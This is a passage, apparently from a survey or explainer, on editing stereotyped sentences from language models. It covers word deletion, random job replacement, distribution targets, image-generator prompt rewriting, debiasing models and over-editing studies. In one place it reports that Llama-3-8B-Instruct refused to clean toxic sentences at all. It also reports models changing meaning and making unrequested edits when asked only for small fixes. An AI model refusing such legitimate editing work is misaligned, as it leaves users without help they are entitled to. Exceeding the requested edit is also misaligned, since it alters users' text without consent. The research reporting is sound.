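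Raj and colleagues also used the openings about jobs and respect from Sheng and colleagues, with 6,000 completions per method, and recorded no refusals. Instructions in the prompt cut the share of completions with negative regard from 10.7% to 5.6%. Much of the new text was praise, such as describing a Black person as both "an accomplished scientist and a successful entrepreneur". In the openings about respect, the improvement was uneven, so the average gap between paired groups, such as Black and White people, stayed at about 9 percentage points.

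The refusal scores are averages over all groups, so they can't show whether some groups lost more detail than others. A sentence editor is likely to cause unequal losses, because it deletes more from sentences about the groups that are stereotyped most. Suppose every sentence starts with 12 words and each cut removes four. If the editor cuts half the sentences about Asian men and a tenth of those about White men, the sentences about Asian men will average 10 words and those about White men 11.6. Every cut may be sensible, but the sentences about White men will still keep more details, such as errands, moods and destinations.

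An editor can detect uneven deletions by counting the words removed for each group, and can restore some detail by replacing the deleted words with something neutral. Making the same cuts for everyone is less helpful. If the editor deleted "crying" from sentences about men as well, the losses would be more even, but the text would also lose its examples of men who defied the stereotype.

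## Putting a neutral detail in place of a stereotyped one

Replacing a deleted detail with a new one keeps a sentence as specific as before, but the editor has to find the new detail. Lyu and colleagues define information addition as inserting a given piece of information about a particular phrase already in the sentence. If the sentence says a man is waiting, an editor can add "for his daughter", which explains the waiting, but not an unrelated remark about the weather.

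A program that performs information addition works a given detail into a sentence, but someone has to choose that detail first. This is the hardest decision, and when the aim is to remove a stereotype, it matters more than the grammar.

### Facts that don't fit

To collect examples, Lyu and colleagues picked 2,000 of their 7,719 sentences at random. A script looked up each noun's most common attribute and relation in Visual Genome, a collection of photograph descriptions. An attribute is a property such as "large", and a relation links two things, as in "customer, waiting to buy, seafood". Each sentence paired with one of these facts became one task.

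Nineteen online workers then tried to write each fact into its sentence, for seven cents per attempt. They answered "N/A" if this was impossible or if the sentence already contained the fact, and they marked whether the result made sense. The instructions gave "The large cat is small" as an example of a grammatical sentence that doesn't make sense. Just over half the fact-sentence pairs failed one of these tests.

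The script failed partly because it matched words by spelling, not meaning. It could add the fact "milk in stock" to a sentence about the stock market, the same kind of mistake that turned revenue "estimates" into revenue "judges". Even when the meaning matches, what customers usually do in photographs has little to do with the customers in a business report. Adding random harmless details to stereotyped sentences is likely to produce many misfits too. Jobs are easier because almost any job title fits after "worked as a".

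Models trained on these pairs did badly. Two annotators rated ten additions from each model, and no model averaged more than 2.55 out of 5 for preserving content, while people averaged 4.80. Lyu and colleagues therefore repaired their example sentence by hand. They changed GPT-2's "The woman worked as a health center" to "The woman worked in a health center", and then to "The woman worked as a doctor in a health center."

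The original sentence is a mistake rather than a stereotype, because it gives a building as the woman's job. Lyu and colleagues label the first step a removal, but it only corrects a preposition. The second step does add information, and "doctor" is a useful addition because a reader who learns only that a woman worked in a health centre may picture a nurse. But they propose choosing the new information at random, which could just as easily have produced "nurse".

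### The test on 49 job sentences

Lyu and colleagues also ran a small test of randomly drawn jobs, in five steps:

1. GPT-2 completed "The man worked as" 50 times and "The woman worked as" 50 times.
2. The researchers listed the 1,000 words closest to "man" and "woman" in GloVe, a table of word embeddings in which words that occur in similar contexts have similar numbers.
3. They counted a sentence as biased if the phrase describing the job contained a listed word. This rule flagged 49 sentences, 21 about men and 28 about women.
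4. They replaced the job in each flagged sentence with one drawn at random from all 100 sentences.
5. Two annotators compared each new sentence with the old one on a five-point scale.

| Rating of the new sentence | Sentences |
|---|---|
| Significantly more biased | 0 |
| Slightly more biased | 0 |
| Little or no change | 22 |
| Slightly less biased | 5 |
| Significantly less biased | 22 |

The paper describes the fourth step as a removal followed by an addition, but the result is a word swap. It differs from the earlier swaps only in the source of the new word. Job names rarely have antonyms, but a replacement can always be chosen from a list of other jobs. Lyu and colleagues don't say whether a model, a script or a person made the replacements, so the ratings show how two readers responded to the new jobs, not how well a program can insert them.

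The main text of the paper reports the 22 clear successes and describes all the other sentences as showing little or no change. This omits the five that became slightly less biased. With those included, 27 of the 49 sentences (55%) improved.

A more important error is in an appendix caption, where the discovery of the 49 biased sentences is wrongly attributed to human annotators. The method description beside it makes clear that the word rule found them. Some of the 49 may never have looked biased to a person, and changing the job in those sentences couldn't make them look less biased. That might explain some of the 22 that didn't change.

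The rule is also crude because it checks whether a job word is close to "man" or "woman", not whether it is closer to one than to the other. Since people use "man" and "woman" in similar contexts, many words will be close to both. Subtracting one closeness score from the other would better indicate whether a job is gendered.

The figure of 22 is an average of the two annotators' counts. The paper gives no measure of their agreement, so they may have chosen the same 22 sentences or largely different ones. Lyu and colleagues publish four sentences that both annotators gave the top rating, so they agreed on at least those four.

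Even if the annotators agreed completely, 49 sentences are a small sample. Lyu and colleagues give no margin of error, but the 95% range for 22 out of 49 is about 32% to 59%, using a standard formula called the Wilson interval. That range accounts for chance variation in the sentences GPT-2 wrote, but not for the possibility that the annotators might have been too generous.

There is some reason to suspect generosity. The test had no control, such as pairs in which the "new" sentence was identical to the old one, which would have shown how often the annotators saw an improvement where there was none. They also rated none of the 49 sentences as worse, which is surprising for jobs drawn at random from a pool that was itself half biased by the researchers' own rule. The paper doesn't list the jobs drawn, but the expected numbers follow from its figures:

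| Where the new job came from | Expected sentences out of 49 |
|---|---|
| A flagged sentence about the same gender | 12 |
| A flagged sentence about the other gender | 12 |
| A sentence that the rule did not flag | 25 |

About 24 of the new jobs should therefore have triggered the same rule again. In the first row, for example, the edit might change a woman's job from nurse to maid. Some of those 12 sentences should have become worse or stayed the same. None did, which could be luck, or the rule may have flagged many harmless jobs. The annotators may also have expected the edited sentence to be better.

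### Counter-stereotypes and neutral details

The four published successes have something in common:

| Sentence | Job before | Job after |
|---|---|---|
| The man worked as a … for the family's hotel until the weekend. | security guard | receptionist |
| The man worked as a … for his father. | driver | personal care aide |
| The woman worked as a … at a resort in a small town. | maid | driver |
| The woman worked as a … at a facility. | nurse | construction worker |

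All four new jobs are counter-stereotypes rather than neutral details, because they give the man a typically female job or the woman a typically male one. A neutral detail is one that people associate about equally with both groups, like "clerk" in the three-job example. In the table, "driver" is the stereotyped job being replaced in the second sentence and the replacement in the third.

The second sentence also shows that changing a person's job can change what the sentence implies about someone else. A man who drives for his father may be working in the family business, but if he is his father's personal care aide, his father is old, ill or disabled.

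When an editor can repair only some of the sentences, counter-stereotypes reduce the imbalance faster than neutral details do. If a model has written about 100 women and made 50 of them nurses and 10 of them drivers, changing a nurse to a driver narrows the gap between the two jobs by two, while changing her to a clerk narrows it by only one.

The disadvantage of reversing a stereotype is that the edit still depends on it. A female construction worker looks like a correction only to someone who expected a man, and an editor who makes the same correction every time creates a new pattern. That pattern can be far from the real proportions. According to van der Linden and colleagues, 85% of the software developers that Gemini invented were women, compared with 20% in US labour statistics. A neutral detail is duller but safer for an editor who has only one sentence and no counts from a larger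 sample.

The test probably favoured counter-stereotypes because annotators saw the old and new versions together. They will notice when a nurse becomes a construction worker, but a change from nurse to clerk may seem slight. Showing the same sentence with a stereotyped, a neutral and a reversed job would reveal how much of the improvement came from the reversal.

The test didn't cover race, where replacing details at random would be harder because many of GPT-2's sentences describe events rather than jobs. For example, the sentence about the man in the BMW needs a different reason for his journey, but there is no data on how often people of each race drive to the station to meet a sister or catch a train.

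### Which jobs to draw from

A random draw needs a distribution, which is a list of options with a probability for each. Lyu and colleagues used the model's pooled output, so a job that appeared in five of the 100 sentences was five times as likely to be drawn as one that appeared once. This requires no outside data and gives women and men the same chance of being assigned each job.

In the three-job example, the pool is 30% nurses, 30% drivers and 40% clerks. The total variation distance, or TV, is 0 when both genders have the same mix of jobs. The effect of the redraw depends on which sentences the editor chooses. On average, it would be:

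| What the editor redraws | Women: nurse / driver / clerk | Men: nurse / driver / clerk | TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 / 10 / 40 | 10 / 50 / 40 | 0.40 |
| Every nurse and driver | 18 / 18 / 64 | 18 / 18 / 64 | 0 |
| Only female nurses and male drivers | 15 / 25 / 60 | 25 / 15 / 60 | 0.10 |
| 40 of the 50 female nurses and 40 of the 50 male drivers | 22 / 22 / 56 | 22 / 22 / 56 | 0 |

In the third row, the editor redraws the occupations of the 50 female nurses: 15 become nurses again, 15 join the 10 women who were already drivers, and 20 become clerks. Women are now drivers more often than men are, so the gap of 0.10 runs in the opposite direction. This is a milder form of what happened when PowerTransformer rewrote only the women in film scripts. The reversal happens because the editor edits every sentence that fits the stereotype and none that defies it, as a careful reader would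 naturally do.

The fourth row shows that the editor could avoid the reversal by leaving a fifth of the stereotyped sentences unchanged. But the editor would have to know the counts for both genders in advance and be willing to skip sentences that look just like the ones already corrected.

The number of clerks rises in all three edited versions because the editor never redraws a clerk. Redrawing every job, including the clerks, would keep the pool at 30, 30 and 40, but would also change many sentences that had nothing wrong with them.

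A more basic weakness is that the pool reflects whatever the model tends to write. If GPT-2 describes some women as prostitutes, a draw from the pool will sometimes put that job in a sentence that was harmless before. An editor could remove demeaning jobs first, but would then be choosing the distribution by hand.

Equal shares avoid this inheritance by giving every job on a list the same probability, but astronauts would then appear as often as shop assistants. The result also depends on how the list divides jobs. Splitting "doctor" into "surgeon", "psychiatrist" and "family doctor" would triple the number of doctors, even if nobody intended that.

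An editor can use labour statistics to get a realistic mix of jobs in two ways. Drawing women's jobs from the statistics for women and men's from those for men reproduces the real gap between them. Drawing everyone's jobs from the statistics for the whole workforce brings TV to 0 and keeps astronauts rare, but it makes the share of women in many jobs unrealistic. If the text contains equal numbers of women and men, about half the people in every job will be women, including half the carpenters. No method can give both genders the same mix of jobs and also match the real share of women in each job.

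### When the model chooses the gender

Much of the recent research reverses the problem by giving the job in the prompt, as in "Write a story about a nurse", and letting the model choose the gender. The neutral choice could then be based on an equal split, the model's overall split, or the real share of women in that job.

The model's own ratio of men to women is a poor choice here. In the stories that Chen and colleagues collected, every model made fewer than 20% of the characters male in the typical occupation, so redrawing characters' genders using that ratio would spread the skew to jobs that didn't have it. Assistant training isn't the only cause, since Gadhia and colleagues found that even before that training, their model assumed a higher share of women than US labour statistics show in nearly all of 84 jobs.

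*Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (Jiang, Keleg and colleagues, 2026) compares the other two targets, real shares and an equal split, for 39 jobs in Britain and the United States. The researchers don't recommend either target for every purpose. Real shares contain facts that matter in applications such as medical diagnosis, but copying them can reinforce existing inequalities. An equal split suits, for example, educational texts meant to show children that any job is open to them.

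Labour statistics describe who holds a job today, which partly reflects who was able to enter it in the past. Gadhia and colleagues use them as a reference point and explicitly not as a target. The categories can also be broad. For the real share of women among "scientists", the team had to use the figure for all life, physical and social science occupations.

An editor must also decide which population's statistics to use. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes a technique for making the company's image generator reflect the diversity of the world's population. That aim is reasonable for a firefighter who could be anywhere, but it can be wrong for a particular place. *Rendering misrepresentation* (Baum and Villasenor, 2024) gives the examples of a street in Reykjavik and a street in Tokyo.

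Whichever target an editor chooses, the direction of the correction depends on the model. Image generators tend to show too few women, while recent chatbots write too many. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) found that women made up 22% of the social workers drawn by Stable Diffusion 2.1, compared with 82% in US statistics, and 17% of its teachers, compared with 74%. A rule that added women would improve those pictures but make Gemini's software developers less realistic. An equal split would bring both closer to the real figures, though it would still leave too few female social workers and too many female developers.

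Getting a model to hit a target is difficult. Jiang and colleagues measured the average gap between the share of each gender that a model produced and the share they wanted. These are the gaps, in percentage points, for US jobs and a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B:

| Method | Short answers, real shares | Short answers, equal split | Stories, real shares | Stories, equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
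| Unmodified model | 13 | 31 | 26 | 38 |
| Target stated in the prompt | 23 | 41 | 26 | 35 |
| Special training | 9 | 6 | 26 | 38 |

In the short answers, stating the target moved the model's output further from it. The special training, which teaches the model to begin with a marker for one gender, chosen at the target rate, and then write text that matches it, worked much better. But in stories about a day in someone's life, even this training made no difference. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model's built-in associations between jobs and genders become harder to override as the text gets longer.

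Random replacement after the model has written the text has a clear advantage here, because the editor can draw from exactly the distribution they choose, without relying on the model to follow it. It also restores variety when a model has given almost everyone in a job the same gender. The advantage is greatest in single sentences, because changing a character's gender in a story means changing a name, every pronoun and perhaps a description, and each change can introduce a mistake.

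### Adding facts that aren't true

Information addition puts an unchecked claim into the text unless the new detail comes from a source. Deletion is safer in this respect. If "The woman worked as a nurse at a facility" is true, then "The woman worked at a facility" is also true, but "The woman worked as a construction worker at a facility" probably isn't.

This matters when the text is about a real person, but not when the woman is imaginary, since the model invented her first job too. If a model completes "Florence Nightingale worked as a" with "nurse", the sentence is true and also fits a stereotype. A program like the one in the 49-sentence test would flag "nurse" if it were on its list, and might replace it with "security guard".

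This problem arose on a large scale in image generation when developers had software add ethnic or gender descriptions to users' prompts. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), ChatGPT rewrote vague requests before passing them to DALL·E 3, partly because early images of people tended to be White, young and female. OpenAI acknowledged that this could change what a user had asked for. In one early case, a picture of a palace for tiny potato kings gained a Filipino man and a young White woman among its potato citizens. In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people after it produced racially diverse Nazis, which Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* attributed to similar rewriting. In Google's own explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) attributed the problem to tuning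 that was meant to show a range of people but didn't account for cases where a range was clearly inappropriate, and didn't mention added words.

The two failures have the same cause. Neither "a firefighter" nor "a German soldier in the 1930s" mentions ethnicity. Specifying the firefighter's ethnicity contradicts nothing, but historical facts largely determine the soldier's. A program that looks only for missing words will treat the two prompts alike. An editor of sentences likewise has to check whether both the sentence and the facts leave a detail open.

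Wording can also determine whether a system adds anything. When Baum and Villasenor asked DALL·E 3 for "a group of rich people", the expanded prompt described a diverse group, though fewer than half of the 20 resulting images showed much diversity. The expanded prompt for "rich people" didn't mention diversity, so the words "a group of" seem to have triggered the addition. A sentence editor that relies on a word list is likely to be just as inconsistent.

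One remedy is to look up the facts before adding a detail. In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) built 756 fact-checked cases to measure how much diversity instructions distort pictures of historical people. They then had a language model recall or retrieve the actual gender and racial make-up of each group, and included that information in the prompt. They report that this made the pictures much more accurate while preserving diversity. The same check would prevent false details about Florence Nightingale, but it can't help with obscure people the model knows nothing about.

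Developers may now report less about this than they used to. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, which covers a much newer image generator, gives results for sexual, violent, hateful and political content, but none for the gender or ethnicity of the people the model draws by default. OpenAI may still run such tests privately.

Adding a detail to the prompt can also change other parts of the result unintentionally. In one of OpenAI's examples, adding "Japanese" to a description of an elderly man reading a newspaper in a park changed the blurred scenery behind him as well as his face. Gadhia and colleagues found a subtler effect in text. When their prompts stated the person's gender, each stage of later training made the content of stories about men more varied, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations. For stories about women, variety increased by only 0.27 standard deviations after the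 first stage and did not reliably increase after the other two. This difference largely disappeared when the prompts left the gender open.

An editor who adds the detail to a finished sentence avoids these side effects, because the model writes nothing afterwards. But the rest of the text stays as it was, including any parts that no longer fit. For example, if the editor changes a nurse to a construction worker, the text may still describe her taking patients' temperatures two sentences later.

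## How a model learns to make the edits

A program can edit a sentence by following handwritten rules or by imitating examples of edited sentences. The StylePTB scripts follow rules and rely on the parse trees in the Penn Treebank, but a sentence that GPT-2 writes has no parse tree. To edit it, a script would need an automatic parser, and the parser's mistakes would cause mistakes in the edit, as when the pronoun program left "dances" unchanged.

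A trained model can edit a sentence without a parse tree, and scripts can still supply its training examples, as they did for the pronoun rewriters. Lyu and colleagues trained models on 90% of the sentence pairs for each edit and kept the rest for tuning and testing. They trained a separate model for each of the 13 edits other than word swaps.

### Learning from pairs

One approach is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a narrow task. GPT-2 receives the original sentence from each pair and has to predict the edited one, word by word. For information addition, the new fact follows the sentence after a semicolon. GPT-2 can already write English, so it mainly has to learn the edit.

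A retrieve-and-edit model searches its training pairs for an original sentence similar to the new one, then adapts the edited version of that sentence. Suppose the task is to delete a clause from "The woman walks home from the theatre crying." The closest training pair might turn "The man drives home from the office whistling" into "The man drives home from the office." The model starts from the shorter sentence and replaces "man," "drives" and "office" with "woman," "walks" and "theatre." The result has no clause at the end because the example had none, so the method depends on finding an example that fits.

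### Scores on StylePTB

Lyu and colleagues scored the models mainly by their overlap with a reference, the edited sentence in the dataset. One such score, BLEU-4, combines four shares:

BLEU-4 = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of words in the output that also occur in the reference, and p₂, p₃ and p₄ are the same shares for runs of two, three and four words. B is 1, or less if the output is shorter than the reference. An output identical to the reference scores 1.

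When an edit is small, a program can score well by doing nothing. The reference for "The controls on cooperatives appeared relatively liberal when first introduced" leaves out "relatively" and "first". If a program returned the sentence unedited, the counts would be:

| Length of run | Runs in the output | Runs also in the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 10 | 8 |
| 2 words | 9 | 5 |
| 3 words | 8 | 3 |
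| 4 words | 7 | 2 |

These counts give a score of 0.47. Information addition has the same problem. The unedited sentence about customers "replacing old stock" would score 0.55, although it doesn't mention the seafood. The published averages look poor beside these figures:

| Edit (BLEU-4) | GPT-2 | Retrieve-and-edit | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective or adverb removal | 0.308 | 0.731 | 0.847 |
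| Prepositional phrase removal | 0.593 | 0.712 | 0.919 |
| Clause removal | 0.176 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| Information addition | 0.121 | 0.275 | 0.624 |

Lyu and colleagues don't list scores for unedited sentences, and two worked examples can't replace a full test. Still, GPT-2's score of 0.308 for deleting an adjective or adverb suggests that it often damaged words it only had to copy. People score below 1 partly because a sentence can have several good edits, while the dataset contains only one reference for each sentence.

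Human ratings point to the same weakness. Two annotators rated ten outputs from each model for each edit, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Edit | Rating | GPT-2 | Retrieve-and-edit | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective or adverb removal | Grammar | 2.65 | 4.65 | 4.95 |
| | Content kept | 3.50 | 4.45 | 4.95 |
| | Edit made | 4.40 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Information addition | Grammar | 2.15 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
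| | Content kept | 2.55 | 2.55 | 4.80 |
| | Edit made | 3.05 | 2.75 | 4.70 |

GPT-2 usually deleted the adjective or adverb but spoiled the rest of the sentence. It scored slightly higher than people at making the removal (4.40 against 4.25), but each average comes from only 20 ratings, so the difference is three points in total and means little. The gaps in the grammar ratings are much larger.

GPT-2 typically fails by repeating words. When it had to emphasize "similar" in a sentence about banks, it wrote "other" and then "applications" six times. Retrieve-and-edit sometimes fails by copying the structure of an unsuitable example. It turned "i much prefer money i can put my hands on" into "the handing of my hands was by something that my hands on it". Both failures come from edits that shift emphasis, which are harder than deletions because they rearrange the whole sentence.

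### Several edits in one pass

Repairing a stereotype can take more than one edit, such as a deletion followed by an addition. Running one model after another risks passing the first model's mistakes to the second. Lyu and colleagues therefore built CS-GPT, a version of GPT-2 that can make several edits at once. Its input is the sentence and, for each kind of edit, a control token, which is a code that specifies the change. For tense, 0 means no change, 1 means future, 2 means past and 3 means present. For deleting a prepositional phrase, 0 means keep it and 1 means delete it.

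Here is what the tokens ask for when the input is "the bond market was unmoved by the economic statistics":

| Tense token | Deletion token | Desired output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | the bond market was unmoved by the economic statistics |
| 3 | 0 | the bond market is unmoved by the economic statistics |
| 0 | 1 | the bond market was unmoved |
| 3 | 1 | the bond market is unmoved |

The paper presents the last combination as a success for CS-GPT. It labels the tense change "To Past", but the output is in the present tense, so code 3 fits.

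Training adjusts the model's weights to make this sum as large as possible, on average over all the pairs:

Σ log P(target word | original sentence, Δ, earlier target words)

Δ stands for the control tokens, and Σ sums over the words of the target, the edited sentence in the dataset. This is called maximum likelihood training because it makes the correct sentence as probable as possible. Suppose that, with the tokens set to 3 and 1, the model gives "the", "bond" and "market" a probability of 0.9 each, "is" 0.5 and "unmoved" 0.8. The sum is −1.23, and the whole sentence has a probability of 0.29. If training raises "is" to 0.9, the sum rises to −0.64 and the sentence's probability to 0.52. The model can improve in this way by learning to change "was" to "is" when given a 3. It also practises copying on some training examples that set every token to 0 and use the original sentence as the target.

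Lyu and colleagues trained another version on single edits only, to test whether the combined examples mattered. Given the bond sentence, this version changed the tense but kept the phrase. Two GPT-2 models run one after the other produced "the bond market is is".

| Combination (BLEU-4) | Two models in turn | CS-GPT, single edits only | CS-GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense and phrase removal | 0.510 | 0.182 | 0.564 |
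| Future tense and phrase removal | 0.524 | 0.137 | 0.518 |
| Future tense and passive voice | 0.065 | 0.047 | 0.185 |

The paper reports that CS-GPT significantly outperforms the alternatives on every combination, but the middle row is a tie. The version trained on single edits did worst in all three rows, so learning two edits separately did not teach the model to combine them. The tests covered only changing tense together with voice and changing tense together with removing a phrase. They did not include a deletion followed by an addition, the combination the 49 job sentences needed.

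### Later models

*Fine-grained Text Style Transfer with Diffusion-Based Language Models* (2023) applied a diffusion model to the same data. A diffusion model starts from random noise, in this case a list of random numbers for each word of the output, and removes the noise step by step. The model refines the numbers using the original sentence and a marker for the edit, then replaces each list with the word whose numbers are closest.

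The model in *Fine-grained Text Style Transfer with Diffusion-Based Language Models* had no earlier training in English, but it scored 0.829 for removing adjectives and adverbs and 0.623 for adding information, both close to human scores. It needed training on all 13 edits to reach these scores. Separate models for each edit scored only 0.664 and 0.308, perhaps because each was trained on too few sentences to learn English grammar. On past tense with phrase removal, a diffusion model scored 0.818, compared with 0.564 for CS-GPT.

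For clause removal, the diffusion model scored higher than people, with 0.781 against 0.685, but that doesn't make it a better editor. A script wrote the references, and a model trained on thousands of the script's deletions can learn its patterns, while a person may sensibly cut a different clause and score lower. The study reports no human ratings. It also replaced every word that appeared fewer than three times in the training data with a marker for unknown words. The training sentences are mostly about business, so a word like "babysitter" might well have been replaced.

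In one example from the study, adding the fact "lazy" to a sentence about a man and the stock market gives "The stock was up three percent according to the lazy man." The edit is correct by the dataset's standard. A model that adds any fact it is given can insert a stereotype as easily as a neutral detail.

Large models can attempt an edit when asked in plain words. Mukherjee, Ojha and Dušek (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Actually Good at Text Style Transfer?*, tested this on turning toxic sentences into clean ones and on reversing the opinion in a review. GPT-3.5 made 99.2% of the toxic English sentences clean, according to a classifier, and scored 73.9 out of 100 for similarity to the originals. Smaller models tended to do well on only one of these measures. Zephyr-7B cleaned 96.8% of the sentences but scored 54.6 for similarity. BLOOM-7B scored 76.1 for similarity, mostly because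 it left the toxicity in, and cleaned only 8.6% of the sentences.

Training examples still helped OPT-6.7B, another small model, which cleaned 11.2% of the sentences when its prompt contained a few examples and 95.8% after fine-tuning on 400 pairs. Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused to clean toxic sentences at all. A model that edits biased sentences could also refuse, since the sentences that most need repair are the most likely to trigger a refusal.

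Better prompts can also help. In *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer*, Yang and Carpuat (2025) had models match the style of a sample text, using a prompt based on how linguists analyse language for different situations. They report that this prompt changed style more strongly and preserved meaning better than earlier prompts.

In *MBIAS*, Raza, Raval and Chatrath (2024) fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small open model, to remove bias from text. They trained it on biased texts from news and social media, paired with harmless versions that GPT-4 wrote and 12 volunteers reviewed. An LLM judge classified 32.2% of the original test texts as biased, compared with 9.5% of the fine-tuned model's rewrites. Mistral without fine-tuning, given two examples in its prompt, did better, at 6.6%. But fine-tuning raised the share of rewrites that kept the facts, from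 82.3% to 88.5%.

Many of these rewrites are new statements rather than small edits. One training pair turns "Migrants tend to send most of their earnings back home" into "Migrants contribute to economic diversity." The new sentence drops the claim about money sent home, whether or not it was true. Given "Women just aren't good at science," the trained model wrote that women "may face challenges in the field of science" but have made significant contributions. Human evaluators gave this rewrite 4.9 out of 5 for keeping the content, although it contradicts the original. They may have been rating whether it stayed on topic. A model trained on such pairs learns to reply to a stereotype, which may be what a moderator wants but doesn't repair a sentence in a story.

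### A reason for every change

UnBias-Plus, which Raza also helped to build, makes its changes easier to inspect by recording where each biased phrase begins and ends, so an editor can accept one replacement and reject another. The developers fine-tuned two small models for the task, with about 8 billion and 4 billion weights. They tested them on 350 news samples from a source outside the training data, using automatic measures and GPT-4o-mini as a judge.

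| Measure | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Bias removed | 60.6% | 57.5% |
| Biased words found | 71% | 85% |
| Quality of replacement phrases (out of 5) | 3.58 | 3.88 |
| Quality of the full rewrite (out of 5) | 3.08 | 3.15 |
| Recognizing unbiased texts (out of 5) | 4.16 | 3.44 |
| Avoiding needless rewriting (out of 5) | 4.44 | 3.97 |
| Invented content | 3.6% | 5.3% |

The smaller model finds more biased words than the larger one but is also more likely to change text that was fine. The larger model therefore probably suits a newspaper that doesn't want its neutral reports altered. Neither comes close to removing all the bias, and full rewrites that score about 3 out of 5 still need an editor.

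The paper gives no scores for human editors, for the same models before fine-tuning, or for a large commercial model, so it is unclear how much the fine-tuning contributed. No person rated the rewrites, so the judge's ratings are the only evidence that they are less biased. The developers recommend the toolkit as an assistant for human reviewers and warn that small models may miss subtle framing. They also say that a different kind of text requires retraining, and news is very different from short completions such as those about a man and a BMW.

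Showing a reason doesn't ensure that the replacement fits the sentence. *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks the fit by having a language model put one replacement into the original sentence and judge whether the result is at least as fluent as before. This check could catch "alike bans" but not a fluent replacement that changes the facts.

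### Changing more than necessary

GPT-2 had trouble copying sentences correctly. Large models can copy, but they often make improvements that nobody asked for. The best measurements of this come from related tasks, such as neutralizing encyclopedia articles, correcting grammar and repairing computer code.

In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 edit 200 passages that Wikipedia's editors had already changed for breaking the site's rule on neutral language. The editors changed an average of 3.8 words, not counting common words such as "the", while GPT-4 changed 13.9. The editors mostly deleted words, while GPT-4 mostly added them. In one case, an editor deleted only the word "unfortunately". GPT-4 deleted it too, but also made many other changes.

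GPT-4 removed 79% of the words that the editors removed (recall), but only 37% of the words it removed were also removed by the editors (precision). When it rewrote each passage directly, telling it to edit only what was necessary raised precision from 37% to 47% and lowered recall from 77% to 67%. Asking it to criticize the passage before rewriting led to even more changes.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on which mistake is worse. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) explains that tests of grammar correction put more weight on precision, because a wrong correction does more harm than a missed error. The usual score is

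F₀.₅ = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)

where P is precision and R is recall. By this formula, the instruction improved GPT-4's score on the Wikipedia passages from 0.41 to 0.50. A publisher who worries more about printing a demeaning sentence than about losing an adjective could reasonably weight recall more heavily.

Readers may not object to the extra changes. Ashkinaze and colleagues showed 147 people GPT-4's versions beside the editors' versions, unlabeled. The participants chose GPT-4's as more neutral about 70% of the time and usually found it more fluent. Wikipedia's editors would still have to check every added word, and extra changes can alter the message. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* that models significantly changed the meaning of people's essays even when asked to correct only the grammar.

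More recent models still over-edit. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, put one or two small bugs into each of 400 short programs, so they knew the smallest possible repair. They then measured

excess = d(model's version, input) − d(smallest repair, input)

Here d is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one version into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. The same measure would work for sentences. Changing "nagged" to "reminded" in "The woman nagged the plumber about the leak" alters one word in eight, so d is 0.125. If a model instead wrote "The woman politely reminded the plumber about the leaking pipe", it would have made four changes in a ten-word sentence, so d would be 0.4 and the excess 0.275.

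The average excess in the code test was 0.195 when the prompt contained only an instruction to repair the code. It fell to 0.131 with an added instruction to keep as much of the original as possible, and slightly more repairs worked. GPT-5.5, at a high reasoning setting, fell from 0.299 to 0.159. Claude Opus 4.7 made small edits even without the added instruction, with an excess less than a quarter of GPT-5.5's. A capable model can therefore avoid over-editing. Within one model family, larger models didn't consistently make smaller repairs.

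Zhu and colleagues also trained models to edit less. Fine-tuning on example repairs, the method that Lyu and colleagues used for GPT-2, worked for the kinds of bugs in the examples but not well for others. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results instead of having it copy an answer, worked better. The model trained this way repaired 78% of the programs with unfamiliar kinds of bugs, with an excess of only 0.05. Testing a sentence for bias is less reliable than testing a program for bugs, so a reward for removing stereotypes would be harder to define.

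Another remedy, described in *HyperEdit* by Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025), is training that concentrates on the words that should change. The paper also scores the changed parts separately, so copying the rest doesn't raise a model's score. The BLEU score for those parts was 9% to 30% higher than with earlier methods. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) describes a method that requires no training. It collects several corrections of the same sentence and keeps only the edits that recur. If four of five rewrites replace "nagged" and only one adds "politely", the vote keeps the replacement and drops the adverb. Voting can't remove an unnecessary change that the model makes every time.

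Finding where to edit may be harder than choosing the new words. *How Should Diffusion Language Models Edit Code?* (2026) reports a small test on 64 Wikipedia sentences. The model scored 0.927 out of 1 for matching the desired edits when it was given their locations, but only 0.376 when another model had to predict the locations. An editor who marks the offending phrase by hand could therefore prevent most of the model's mistakes.

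Small errors add up when a model edits the same text repeatedly. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) asked models to make a large change to a document and then reverse it, so that a perfect editor would return the original. GPT 5.4's documents scored 94.3 out of 100 for similarity to the originals after one round trip and 71.5 after ten. Claude 4.6 Opus finished at 73.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 80.9. These changes, such as splitting an account book into several files, are far more demanding than replacing the word "nurse", so one small edit should do much less damage. But running a long story through a model once for each stereotype creates many chances for it to alter something else.

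Giving four of the models software for making targeted changes, which should prevent this, made their results slightly worse. Laban and colleagues found that the models often wrote out whole files anyway. A stricter method is to have the model supply only the replacement phrase and let ordinary code insert it. This guarantees that every other word stays the same, including any that no longer fit.

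## Judging whether a rewrite is less biased

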